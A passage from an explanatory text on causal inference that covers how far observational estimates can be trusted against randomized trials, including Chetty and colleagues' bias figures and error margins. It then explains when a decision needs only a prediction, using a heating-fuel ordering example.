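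The non-experimental estimates and the trial estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The typical error (root mean squared error) was $2,073 for the non-experimental estimates and $2,126 for the trials, which are also imprecise because of their limited size. The $2,073 figure assumes the larger groups of participants available outside trials. With the same participants as in the trials, the non-experimental error is $2,257, slightly worse than the trials.

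Chetty and colleagues also measured how the method and the data contributed. The table gives the typical bias, with random error removed, when the comparison group is large and drawn from the same areas as the participants.

| Features | Linear regression | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to LaLonde's | $3,746 | $3,279 |
| Full set | $2,698 | $1,717 |

The longer work histories were especially important. Demographics alone gave a bias of $10,603. The propensity correction mattered little with so much data, since subtracting predicted from actual earnings without it gave a bias of $1,900.

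The estimates were still not unbiased, and a statistical test firmly rejected the idea that they were. Chetty and colleagues therefore treat the bias as a source of uncertainty. If φ is the typical bias across the trials and σ is the standard error of a new estimate, its total error is

√(φ² + σ²),

and the margin is 1.96 times this amount. With φ = $1,717, even an unlimited number of participants would leave a margin of about $3,365. A Los Angeles programme that raised earnings by about $2,000 in its trial would fall within it, so the method could not tell such an effect from zero.

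This margin applies only where people select themselves into a programme in much the same way as in the trials. It can be far wider in other fields. *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2024) used 44 trials from developing countries in a similar way and found that even an infinitely large observational study could reliably detect only effects above 0.3 standard deviations. A builder who has several suitable past experiments can calculate φ for a what-if tool and print the wider margin next to each answer.

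### Decisions that need only a prediction

Many decisions don't require a causal estimate at all. Suppose that a building manager has to order heating fuel for the winter. The order, a, does not change how much fuel the building will need, so

E[Y | X = x, do(a)] = E[Y | X = x],

and an accurate predictor gives the right answer. It can use any feature that is available in time, including effects and colliders, because nobody is going to change the features.

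The manager needs to know what each kind of error costs. If running short by one unit costs three times as much as having one unit left over, the best order is the amount that has a 3/(3 + 1) = 75% chance of meeting demand. A model trained on squared error predicts average demand, which is usually less than that amount, so the manager needs a model that predicts the 75th percentile of demand.

The manager can't use the same forecast to estimate how much fuel new insulation would save, because insulation changes the outcome. Similarly, the people with the highest predicted risk aren't necessarily those who would benefit most from help. If a treatment lowers one patient's risk from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%, a predictor of untreated risk ranks the first patient higher, although the treatment lowers the second patient's risk by five times as many percentage points.

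A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts. If the manager responds to a high forecast by turning down the thermostats, the building will use less fuel than the model predicted, and the records from that winter will reflect the manager's response as well as the building's behavior.
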